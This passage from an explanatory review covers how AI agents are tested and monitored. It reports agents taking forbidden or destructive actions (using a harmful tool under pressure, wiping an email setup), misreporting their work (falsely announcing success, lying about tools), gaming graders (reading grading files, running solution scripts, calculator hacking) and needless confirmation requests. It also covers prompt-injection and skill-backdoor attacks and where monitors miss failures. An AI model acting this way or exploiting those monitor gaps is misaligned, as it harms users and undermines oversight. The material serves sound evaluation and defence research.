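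Results in one subject were also poor predictors of results in another. Under pressure, o4-mini used the harmful tool in 4.3% of biology tasks and 31.3% of computer security tasks.

Besides whether each run passed or failed, the researchers recorded how often a model tried the safe tool before turning to the harmful one, and how much pressure it had received by then. In runs where they gave in, GPT-4o did so after almost six messages on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro after about one. A monitor could treat repeated calls to a failing tool as an early warning, but it would have little time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tried the safe tool only 1.5 times on average before using the harmful one.

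These figures come from a deliberately harsh test. A real payment service that times out usually works again later, and an agent that has declined once doesn't normally face a dozen more demands from increasingly senior managers. The 12 models date from 2024 and 2025, so their percentages shouldn't be read as rates for current agents. Sehwag and colleagues have released the code, so developers can run the test on newer models.

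### The same agents with and without attackers

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of normal and adversarial conditions, using a much larger simulation with more than 50 environments in 14 domains, including imitations of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. It tests eight agents on 2,806 ordinary tasks, 1,998 indirect attacks and 1,878 direct attacks. In an indirect attack, an outsider interferes with something the agent reads or uses while it works for an honest user. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker.

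A program checks the environment after each attack to see whether it succeeded, for example whether money has left an account. This avoids the errors of a language model judge. The table lists the results, with the software around each model in the first column.

| Software and model | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 55.7% | 47.9% |
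| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.3% | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 36.2% | 28.5% | 46.5% |

The two best agents at ordinary work differ by less than one percentage point on it, but indirect attacks succeeded three times as often against one as against the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness is mostly uncorrelated with usefulness, and the table supports this. The rank correlation between completing ordinary tasks and falling for attacks is only 0.21 for indirect attacks and 0.07 for direct ones, while the correlation between falling for the two kinds of attack is 0.79. Eight agents are too few for precise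 correlations, and some of them share a model or software, but a developer would learn far more about an agent's vulnerability to one kind of attack by simulating the other kind than by simulating ordinary work.

The success rates are not forecasts of real attacks, because Chen and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on another agent, GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's software. A real attacker's first attempt might be much less likely to succeed. When they asked the agents to do the same harmful things without a crafted attack, almost all refused. Selecting attacks this way may also raise the success rate more for agents that resemble the one used to develop them. With GPT-5.2 as the model, indirect attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's software and 35.6% in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenClaw's safer design, but part of it could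 be because the attacks were better suited to OpenAI's software.

A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent is incompetent. Attacks count only if they fully achieve their goal, and GPT-OSS-120B often complied with attacks but failed to complete them, as it did with most ordinary tasks. Its 28.5% rate for indirect attacks looks better than the rates for five more capable agents. The joint test had the same problem, because an agent that never reached the sensitive data appeared to have protected it.

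Attack success rates differ widely between domains, which an overall rate does not show. Direct attacks on Claude Code succeeded 3.8% of the time in travel and 75.1% of the time in medical services. A developer who moved the agent from a travel company to a hospital would need new adversarial runs, even if its model, instructions and software stayed the same.

Checking only the final state of the environment discards the order of events. Agents running in OpenAI's and Google's software frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. Chen and colleagues suspect that this software encourages agents to send several tool calls at once, before considering the result of each. The agent's last message would show only the refusal, and the final state only the successful attack. Only the trajectory shows that the action came before the refusal, which suggests making the agent call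 its tools one at a time.

Developers could use the platform to record such sequences for a baseline, since they can reset an environment to the same starting point and replay a run. The indirect attacks are also built on ordinary tasks, so developers can compare the same work with and without an attacker. The benchmark lacks a matching version with a hazard but no attacker. The joint test and *PropensityBench* include hazards, but they use different agents and tasks, so their results can't fill this gap.

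### Two weeks of open-ended probing

All three experiments used failures that their designers had anticipated. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead let 20 AI researchers interact freely with a group of agents for two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, persistent memory, a chat server and nearly unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. Participants made ordinary requests and also tried to break the agents.

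A researcher asked an agent she didn't own to keep a secret, and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she approved a drastic solution, it wiped its own email setup and announced success. Its owner could no longer use the agent's email, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Hardly anyone would think to include this in a list of test scenarios, but a baseline of ordinary email work would probably have flagged the wipe, because agents rarely remove their own mail software.

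Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed the number when somebody asked for the whole email. In simulated runs with only direct requests, the agent would have appeared to protect personal data. Even within one condition, an agent's behaviour in one scenario can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

Some failures occurred without an attacker. The owners told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. The owners fixed this over several days by revising the instructions.

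Shapira and colleagues say that they did not try to estimate failure rates. They report at least ten significant security breaches, but nobody counted the attempts, and participants pursued whatever seemed promising. The agents also had more freedom than usual, and the experiment let untrusted people talk to them directly, against OpenClaw's security advice. The results therefore show that certain failures are possible, but not that they are common, even among OpenClaw agents.

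Researchers can turn an accidental discovery into a fixed scenario. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner shut one of them down before it emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then deliberately tried four ways to create a loop. In the first attempt, the agent checked some files for a few minutes and sensibly stopped. In the second, it started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the job was done. In the fourth, two agents exchanged messages for about an hour. These four requests would be an ordinary set of simulated scenarios if researchers ran each one repeatedly and counted the outcomes.

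Shapira and colleagues publish raw logs of the conversations and agent sessions, so other researchers can study the sequences of actions as well as the verdicts. The logs would make a poor reference for normal behaviour because so much of the activity was provocation. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions and memory, so they had changed somewhat by the second week, and a baseline recorded at the start might have been out of date by then. Researchers seldom study this problem. Of the 262 papers that *Beyond Component Testing* classifies, 105 are mainly about how agents behave and only 14 about whether test results stay valid over time.

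## Experiments on telling bad runs from normal ones

A developer who has recorded many simulated runs still needs software to detect bad runs later. Researchers have tested several such detectors since 2025. The detectors score well on bad runs made by altering good ones, but much less well on runs in which an agent failed on its own.

### Learning a workflow from normal runs

TraceAegis, the detector that Liu and colleagues built for a clinic agent and a procurement agent, learns only from recorded normal runs. It sorts the tools into levels, then splits each run into short units, such as the three calls that send a patient to one department. A language model turns each unit into a rule (a patient with knee pain goes to orthopaedics), then merges similar rules, so that one rule sends patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if the calls in any unit follow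 an order that never occurred in the normal runs. If the order did occur, a language model checks whether the rule's conditions hold.

Liu and colleagues produced the 300 bad runs for each agent. In half of them, an improper request or a manipulated tool reply led the agent to call its tools in a new sequence. In the other half, the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong, such as a department that didn't suit the symptoms. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 141 of the clinic agent's 150 runs with a new sequence and 148 of its 150 runs with wrong content. For the procurement agent, it caught all 150 runs with a new sequence and 130 of the 150 with wrong content. The learned rules helped, since DeepSeek-V3 without them caught only 84 of those 150 content errors. The content check also needs a capable model, since TraceAegis with the smaller Gemma 3 caught only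 64 of the procurement agent's content errors, though it still caught every new sequence.

The published precision and recall (the share of bad runs that a detector catches) are consistent with a test on equal numbers of normal and bad runs. They imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs (3%) for the clinic agent and 21 in 300 (7%) for the procurement agent. If only 1% of the clinic agent's runs were bad, the detector's precision would fall from 97% to about 23%.

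The bad runs also suit the detector, because each one breaks either the order or the content of the workflow, which are the two things TraceAegis checks. The trial at a technology company is a somewhat harder test because the company's own testers devised attacks on a working system. That system searches software for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. In one attack, the testers hid a payload in a configuration file, and after fetching it, the agent wrote its report before checking how the program ran. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such attacks. Liu and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the trial, so it isn't clear how often TraceAegis would have flagged the company's ordinary work.

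### Bad runs made from good ones

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network on 5,752 good runs from two public collections. One part of the network converts the task into 128 numbers. The other reads the steps in order, compresses them into another 128 numbers and reconstructs the steps from these. Training moves the two sets of numbers closer together when the run belongs to the task and further apart when it doesn't. It also reduces reconstruction errors. The network can therefore detect runs that don't suit their task and runs with an odd sequence of steps.

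To make bad runs, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three steps that made no sense in context. In one telecoms task, the agent checks roaming charges, upgrades a phone and adds international calling, then searches for new apps to download. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.88 on one collection and 0.94 on the other. It did worse on long runs, scoring 0.87 on runs of 11 or more steps and 0.96 on runs of two to five.

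The network learned only from good runs, but Advani set its alert threshold with the help of bad runs that GPT-5 had altered in the same way, so the test did not involve an unknown kind of failure. Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity and adds two outside collections: 3,802 bad runs from a security benchmark and 184 failures in systems with several agents. The network caught 86% and 92% of these. But neither collection included normal runs, so a program that flagged every run would have caught 100%. The network may also have flagged some runs only because their format differed from that of the runs it learned from.

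Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind TraceAegis, altered runs more realistically in *TrajAD*. They changed one step of a good run and had a language model continue from there, so the later steps followed from the error. This produced 31,742 bad runs, each paired with its original. About a third fail at the task, a third waste steps on loops or detours, and a third carry on although the task is impossible or already finished.

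The team then trained TrajAD, a model with 4 billion parameters, on both the good and the bad runs. TrajAD is not a baseline in the strict sense, because it learns what bad runs look like. Its F1 score, averaged over good and bad runs, was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the same model without the training. The training made a much bigger difference to finding the error. TrajAD identified the faulty step 54% of the time, and the untrained model 6%. A model twice as large did no better.

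### Runs that failed without help

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used unaltered runs. They gave the airline and retail tasks of *τ-bench* to the small model Llama-3.1-8B, with another language model playing the customers. Only 64 of the 660 runs left the database in the correct state. These 64 "trusted" runs became the reference, and the other 596 were the bad runs. Most of the failures were easy to overlook because the agent gave up early and ended with a polite message.

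Their main detector uses the agent's internal activations. Each time the agent is about to act, the software records 4,096 numbers from the model's last layer. It calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each number over the trusted runs. For a step in a new run with activations h₁ to h_d, the distance from normal is

z = √[ (1/d) × Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² ],

where d is 4,096. An ordinary step has a z of about 1. The deviation score of the run is its highest z. When Naagarajan and Streif score a trusted run, they first remove it from the reference.

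They compared this detector with six others on the same runs. The table gives the AUROC of each, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the detector uses | Both jobs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated tool calls and repeated text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Tool-to-tool steps missing from the trusted runs | 0.619 | – | – |
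| Text embedding of the agent's messages | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| A language model's judgement | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Activations distinguished bad runs from normal ones best, but counting steps did nearly as well and takes almost no computation. The confidence intervals for AUROC overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for activations, 0.652 to 0.777 for step counts). Some of the activations' success also comes from run length, since a longer run has more chances to include an unusual step. When Naagarajan and Streif controlled for transcript length, the AUROC for activations fell to 0.679.

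Length is an unreliable signal by itself. Failing airline agents tended to work longer before giving up, while failing retail agents produced slightly shorter transcripts than successful ones. A developer who used the airline results to set an alarm for long transcripts would do slightly worse than chance at spotting failures in retail.

The detector based on tool-to-tool steps is the closest to the refund agent's Markov chain, and its score of 0.619 is discouraging. An agent that looks up a customer, gives up and transfers the call has still used its tools in an ordinary order. Looking for loops didn't help much either. That detector's check for repeated tool calls found them in only 27% of the failing runs, and in 14% of the trusted ones.

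The judge, Mistral Small, did worst, although it read the whole conversation, including the customer's requests. It labelled 99% of all runs as failures, so Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by how probable it considered failure, but this was no better than chance. The transcript often doesn't show whether the database is correct, and because some tasks require no change to it, a successful run can end in a polite transfer to a human, just as a failed one can. A judge that could inspect the database would have a much easier task. Naagarajan and Streif tested only one judge with one prompt, but they cite a study of five judges and five prompting methods in which no combination exceeded 0.65 on a newer version of the benchmark.

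A deviation score is least useful for failures that involve a tool error, because a developer can flag the error directly. Naagarajan and Streif repeated the test with 73 failures and 62 successes that had no tool errors. The AUROC for activations fell to 0.624 (confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). For the text embedding it was 0.582, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Each method catches some failures that the other misses. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange items using an order number it had made up, #W0000000. The message read like any other exchange request, but the activations were unusual. In an airline run, the agent's first and only action was to transfer the customer, which produced unusual text but fairly normal activations. On a smaller set of 144 failures, both detectors caught 62, the text embedding alone caught 28, the activations alone caught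 18, and both missed 36. Using the two together would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

Tests on arithmetic and on questions about financial tables gave similar results. In these tests, a run counted as bad if its final answer was wrong. The activations beat the text embedding in six of seven comparisons, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.81.

### Whether altered runs resemble real failures

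An altered run contains a faulty step because someone inserted it. Naagarajan and Streif looked for such a step in real failures by replaying them and checking, at each point, whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) contained a step that made the right result impossible. The rest had no faulty step because the agent never did what the task required.

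This share depends on the agent and its job. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 2% in retail and 36% in airline tasks. For the more capable GPT-4.1, on the newer version of the benchmark, it was 63% in retail and 87% in telecoms. Runs with an inserted error may therefore represent the failures of a capable customer-service agent better than those of a weak one. But runs with errors often have more than one. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the 143 runs in TRAIL, a collection of agent runs with annotated errors, contain several, with an average of four.

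Language models' performance as judges also suggests that altered runs are easier to detect than real failures. On Advani's altered runs, Gemini Flash 1.5 reached an F1 score of 0.95 without special training, slightly better than the 0.92 of Advani's own network. On the failures of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Small did no better than chance. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differed. Still, a reader of the transcript can notice a search for new apps in the middle of a phone upgrade, but not a reservation that is missing from a database.

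Alterations can also leave artefacts, like the packet counters in the DARPA traffic. GPT-5 inserted extra steps into Advani's runs, so the bad ones are longer than the originals, and a detector could use length to help identify them without detecting anything odd about the steps. In the runs for TrajAD, a language model wrote everything after the error, so a detector could learn that model's style. Neither paper compares its detector with a simple rule such as counting steps.

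Naagarajan and Streif tested methods for identifying the step at which a run went wrong. For the small model's failed retail runs, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time, and no method that read the run was nearly as accurate. This rule works because their labels put the failure at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. When they counted only failures with a step that put the goal out of reach, the rule was hardly better than guessing.

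### A reference that depends on the simulated customer

Naagarajan and Streif also changed the model that played the customers while keeping the agent's settings the same. The text detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer to 0.547 with Qwen2.5-32B, barely better than chance. The AUROC for activations changed little, from 0.781 to 0.810. The text detector reads only the agent's messages, so the new customers must have changed what the agent wrote, or how successful and failed runs differed in wording.

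The estimates are rough because the two sets contain only 21 and 13 successful runs, but the drop is large and a serious problem for simulated baselines. Real customers probably differ from GPT-4o at least as much as Qwen2.5-32B does, so a text detector that works well in simulation could fail as soon as it is used with real customers. Detection from activations still worked after the change, but the test only replaced one simulated customer with another.

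Two other tests were more encouraging. In the first, Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to the trusted ones until they made up 30% of the reference. The AUROC for activations stayed at about 0.84 to 0.85, while the text detector's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They explain that most steps in a failed run are normal, so a few bad steps hardly change the averages. This is reassuring for a developer who accidentally includes some failures, but it doesn't help with a fault that occurs in every run, like the refund agent's missing identity check.

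In the second test, Naagarajan and Streif made the agent's choices more random after recording the reference. The AUROC on airline tasks fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and building a new reference brought it back to 0.814. Extra randomness is a mild change compared with a new model or a new set of tools, and they say a deployment with either of those needs its own reference. The reference can be small. On the set with 21 successes, a reference built from five trusted runs worked nearly as well as one built from all 21.

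### Precision when most runs succeed

Naagarajan and Streif combined activations, text and tool errors into one score and set the threshold to flag 10% of good runs. The detector caught 63% of failures, and 98% of its alerts were correct. But 87% of the runs in that test were failures, so even random alerts would have been correct about 87% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif also calculated what their results would mean for an agent that usually succeeds.

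The same detector's precision is 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% fail. In 1,000 runs with ten failures, it would catch about six of them and raise 99 false alarms. A stricter threshold that flags 5% of good runs raises precision to 10% at the 1% failure rate, but catches slightly fewer failures. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that people should use a detector like this to choose which runs to read first, not to replace their review.

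### How much normal runs differ

False alarms are hard to avoid partly because an agent can do the same task differently each time. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. They ran it in an isolated virtual machine and recorded the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it started. In one task, the agent ran a few lines of code to look up seven publications. This appears as a single action in its log, but the system calls include 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications.

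They reduce each run to the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each. For each of the three types, they convert the counts into proportions. If pᵣ and qᵣ are the proportions of item r in two runs, the similarity is

Σ min(pᵣ, qᵣ) / Σ max(pᵣ, qᵣ).

The similarity between two runs is calculated separately for commands, files and hosts. It is 1 if the runs have the same items in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no items in common. For example, a run that contacts Crossref 10 times and another site twice has a host similarity of 1 with a run that contacts Crossref 20 times and the other site 4 times. The overall similarity is the average of the three values.

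Bühler and colleagues ran three recent models three times on each of 77 tasks. With GPT-5.6 Terra, sets of three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60. When the researchers replaced one or two runs in each set with runs of another task, the average fell to 0.30. Across all three models, same-task sets were more alike than mixed sets in 92.2% of comparisons.

The method therefore captures something about what the agent is doing. But the test was easy, because the researchers paired each task with the one whose instructions differed most from its own. A bad run of the same task would usually be much harder to tell from a normal one, and with an average similarity of only 0.60, normal runs vary enough that a bad one could go unnoticed.

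One unusual run came from a task in which the model GLM-5.3 Flash had to find invented references in a bibliography. Two of its three runs used similar commands (a similarity of 0.67). The third had a similarity of only 0.36 to each of them, because the agent also tried web searches when Crossref returned no clear matches. All three runs passed every test. An alarm on the third would have led a reviewer to a few searches that nobody had asked for, which are worth knowing about but not obviously harmful.

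Passing the tests doesn't mean a run is acceptable, either. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed. Two of the researchers inspected the records and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of these combinations (18%). In eight, the agent had used the network in ways the task didn't call for. In six, all with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it had read the files used to grade it. In two cases, it had run the benchmark's solution script instead of working out the answer. Like the data leaks in the joint test by Singapore and South Korea, all of this would count as normal in a reference built from successful runs.

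### Four letters for an agent's steps

A much coarser encoding reduces variation by ignoring most details. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, labels each step as explore (X), execute (E), plan (P) or verify (V). An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, writes a correction and tests it produces X-X-E-V. Deng applied this to 347 runs from eight days in which people used an agent for programming, web searches and documents. About 321 of the runs succeeded.

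Only one three-letter pattern was associated with a significantly lower success rate. Of the 42 runs in which the agent planned, explored and planned again (P-X-P), 83% succeeded, compared with 94% of the others. An alarm for this pattern would have caught 7 of the 26 failures and raised 35 false alarms. Because there are 64 possible patterns, a single result significant at the 5% level is also weak evidence.

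A more troubling finding for baselines is that a rare step can be a good sign. The agent verified its work immediately after only 2.1% of its execution steps, yet all 20 runs that included such a check succeeded. On the refund agent's scale of surprise, a step with a probability of 2.1% scores 3.9 (−ln 0.021), so a detector would treat these checks as suspicious. Deng found the same shortage of checks in 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, an independent coding agent. The P-X-P pattern could not recur there because SWE-agent issues a command on every turn, so it never produces a planning step.

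### Fixed prohibitions

Bühler and colleagues also tested a detector that needs no reference. It checks each system call against fixed rules covering four groups of actions: reading passwords and private keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts that are not on the task's list.

The test used attacks hidden in skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. The researchers chose one attack from each of five categories. They ran each task five times with a line telling the agent to run a malicious script and five times without it, 50 runs in all. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the line. The rules caught 14 of these 18 runs and raised no false alarms.

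The rules raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without an attack. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 9%, and the true upper limit is somewhat higher because these runs cover only five tasks. This is still better than a detector that flags 10% of good runs by design. The rules' alerts are also easier to interpret, because they name the program that opened a private key, while a high z shows only that something about the agent's activations was unusual.

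All four misses were backdoors. The script added the attacker's server to the places where Git, a program for storing versions of code, can send the project. This changed only a settings file inside the workspace, where the agent may write freely. The harm would come later, if the agent sent code to that server. A rule against new servers would catch the change, but someone would have to think of the rule and decide which tasks need an exception. A comparison with normal runs might also catch it if the agent rarely edits Git's settings. Bühler and colleagues didn't try their similarity measure on attacks.

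Prohibitions also don't cover failures to act. An agent that transfers a customer without making the requested change has broken no rule about files, privileges or hosts, and most of the failures in Naagarajan and Streif's experiment were of this kind. Bühler and colleagues distinguish prohibitions from obligations for this reason. A single system call can violate a prohibition, but a monitor can tell that an agent has missed an obligation only when the run ends. It therefore makes sense to stop an agent as soon as it breaks a prohibition, and to use a deviation score afterwards to choose which of the remaining runs people should read.

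### Known and withheld kinds of failure

To test how well a detector handles novel failures, researchers would need to withhold one kind of failure while building the detector and setting its threshold, then test it on that kind of failure and on normal runs from the same source. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with TrajAD, but withheld a kind of task instead. They trained one version on mathematics, reasoning, programming and web browsing, then tested it on tasks in simulated physical environments. It scored 0.831, almost the same as a version also trained on those tasks (0.838), but was clearly worse at finding the faulty step (38% compared with 53%).

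This is good evidence that the detector works on unfamiliar tasks. But the errors in the new tasks were of the same three types as in training, and the researchers had inserted them in the same way. Training on two types and testing on the third would have given more evidence about how well the detector catches novel failures.

Advani's outside collections probably contain unfamiliar kinds of failure, but they include no normal runs, so nobody can tell whether the network detected the failures or just the unfamiliar source. TraceAegis's reference contained no bad runs, so every attack was new to the system, although its designers had also decided what an attack would look like.

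Naagarajan and Streif's experiment comes closest to a fair test, because no failures influenced their detector and nobody chose how the agent would fail. It also produced the lowest scores. When they used known failures to choose the best weights for activations, text and tool errors, the AUROC rose only from 0.859 to 0.862. This suggests that the main limit was the signals themselves rather than a lack of failure examples, although a small benefit would have been hard to see with just 21 successful runs in that comparison.

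The failures in their experiment also mostly harmed only the customer who didn't get help. On the smaller set, they separated runs in which the agent attempted a wrong change to the database from runs in which it gave up. The activations detected the wrong changes better, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.76 for the runs in which the agent gave up. This is promising, since a wrong change usually matters more than a missing one. But tool errors were common in the runs with wrong changes, so an ordinary error check might have caught many of the same failures.

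## Simulated behaviour compared with behaviour after release

A detector that works on simulated runs may fail on real ones, just as Naagarajan and Streif's text detector failed when they changed the simulated customer. The most direct way to check a simulation is to record its predictions, release the model and then measure the same behaviour in real use. OpenAI has done this for several of its chat models, and the Brazilian digital bank Nubank has compared simulated and real conversations with its customer-service agents.

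### From old conversations to a forecast

Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, reuses conversations that people have already had with an older model. Suppose the online shop wants to put a new model behind its refund agent. It would pick a random customer message from last month's conversations, keep everything up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The new model would then write the next reply. Nobody has to invent a customer, and common requests come up as often as they do in practice. (When the researchers asked a model to spot tests, it flagged simulated conversations about as rarely as real ones.)

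A language model then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the developer's list. The developer adds any that matter, writes a grading prompt for each kind and freezes all the prompts. The forecast for each kind is the share of simulated replies that its grader flags. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and checks whether the list was complete, whether each misbehaviour became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were. The prompts have to stay frozen because a stricter grader would flag more misbehaviour even if the model behaved as predicted.

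The forecast covers only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how the user reacts and what the model does next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates didn't improve meaningfully.

The researchers studied four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. More than half were with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of ChatGPT's use. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful or disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

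The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but later improved the simulator and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so they made the main forecasts without knowing the outcome, though not entirely before release. After seeing the results, they found two mistakes in the figures they compared their method with. Correcting these made their method look worse, and they report the corrected analysis.

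### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. The first uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The second assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one did in real use.

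The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases across the three forecast releases, the real rate of one kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). However, three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model produced any unsafe replies to those prompts, so they couldn't predict a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

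The predicted rates were usually the right order of magnitude. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
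|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation came closer to the real rate than assuming no change did in the top four rows, but it did worse in the bottom four. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, and the researchers' main statistical test showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66).

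That test depends heavily on the most common kinds of misbehaviour. If the graders flag K of N real replies, a forecast p gets the score

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where lower is better. For a rare misbehaviour with true rate r, predicting half the true rate makes the score worse by about 0.19r compared with a perfect forecast. The same relative error therefore costs 60 times as much for a misbehaviour that is 60 times as common. Fabricated facts were GPT-5.4's most common misbehaviour in real use, and without them the simulation would have had the better average score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the grader for fabricated facts is also known to be less precise. But leaving out an inconvenient category afterwards would defeat the purpose of registering the test, and without the category for lying about tools, where the simulation did best, it would have lost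 clearly.

The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed. It beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, because assuming no change works well when little changes. However, a developer doesn't know before release which categories will move.

The simulation's largest error was its forecast for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would become much rarer with GPT-5.4, and a developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Instead, the behaviour became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate.

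### Why the largest errors occurred

A forecast can go wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated environment doesn't work like the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release by having the model respond again, in simulation, to openings from its own real conversations. Since the openings were the same, any difference between the simulated and real rates, apart from chance, came from differences between the simulated and real environments. They measured the effect of changed conversations by comparing these replies with those GPT-5.4 gave, in the same simulated environment, to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations.

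The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 40 of 100,000 real replies. In simulation, it misbehaves in 20 of 100,000 replies on openings from its own conversations and 40 of 100,000 on openings from GPT-5.2's. The forecast from the older conversations is exactly right only because the simulated environment halves the rate and the older conversations double it.

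Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. OpenAI considers this good news because a company can improve its simulator more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

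A developer can't separate the errors this way before release, because nobody has had a real conversation with the new model. But it can test the simulator on the current model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 respond again to openings from its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then compared the two models' simulated rates with each other, not with real rates. The ratio between the simulated rates is correct only if the simulator changes both models' rates by the same factor, for example by halving the rate of harassment for each.

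The simulated GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but the simulator had greatly underestimated the same behaviour two releases earlier, and OpenAI has published little evidence that its improvements fixed that error. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulator too much in the meantime.

Behaviour also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions. The variation is a reason to use the most recent conversations for a forecast. It is also a problem for an alarm with a fixed baseline, because the share of bad replies can drift even when the model stays the same.

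### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested what an outsider could do with public ones. They used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024 from volunteers who shared their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last reply in every conversation.

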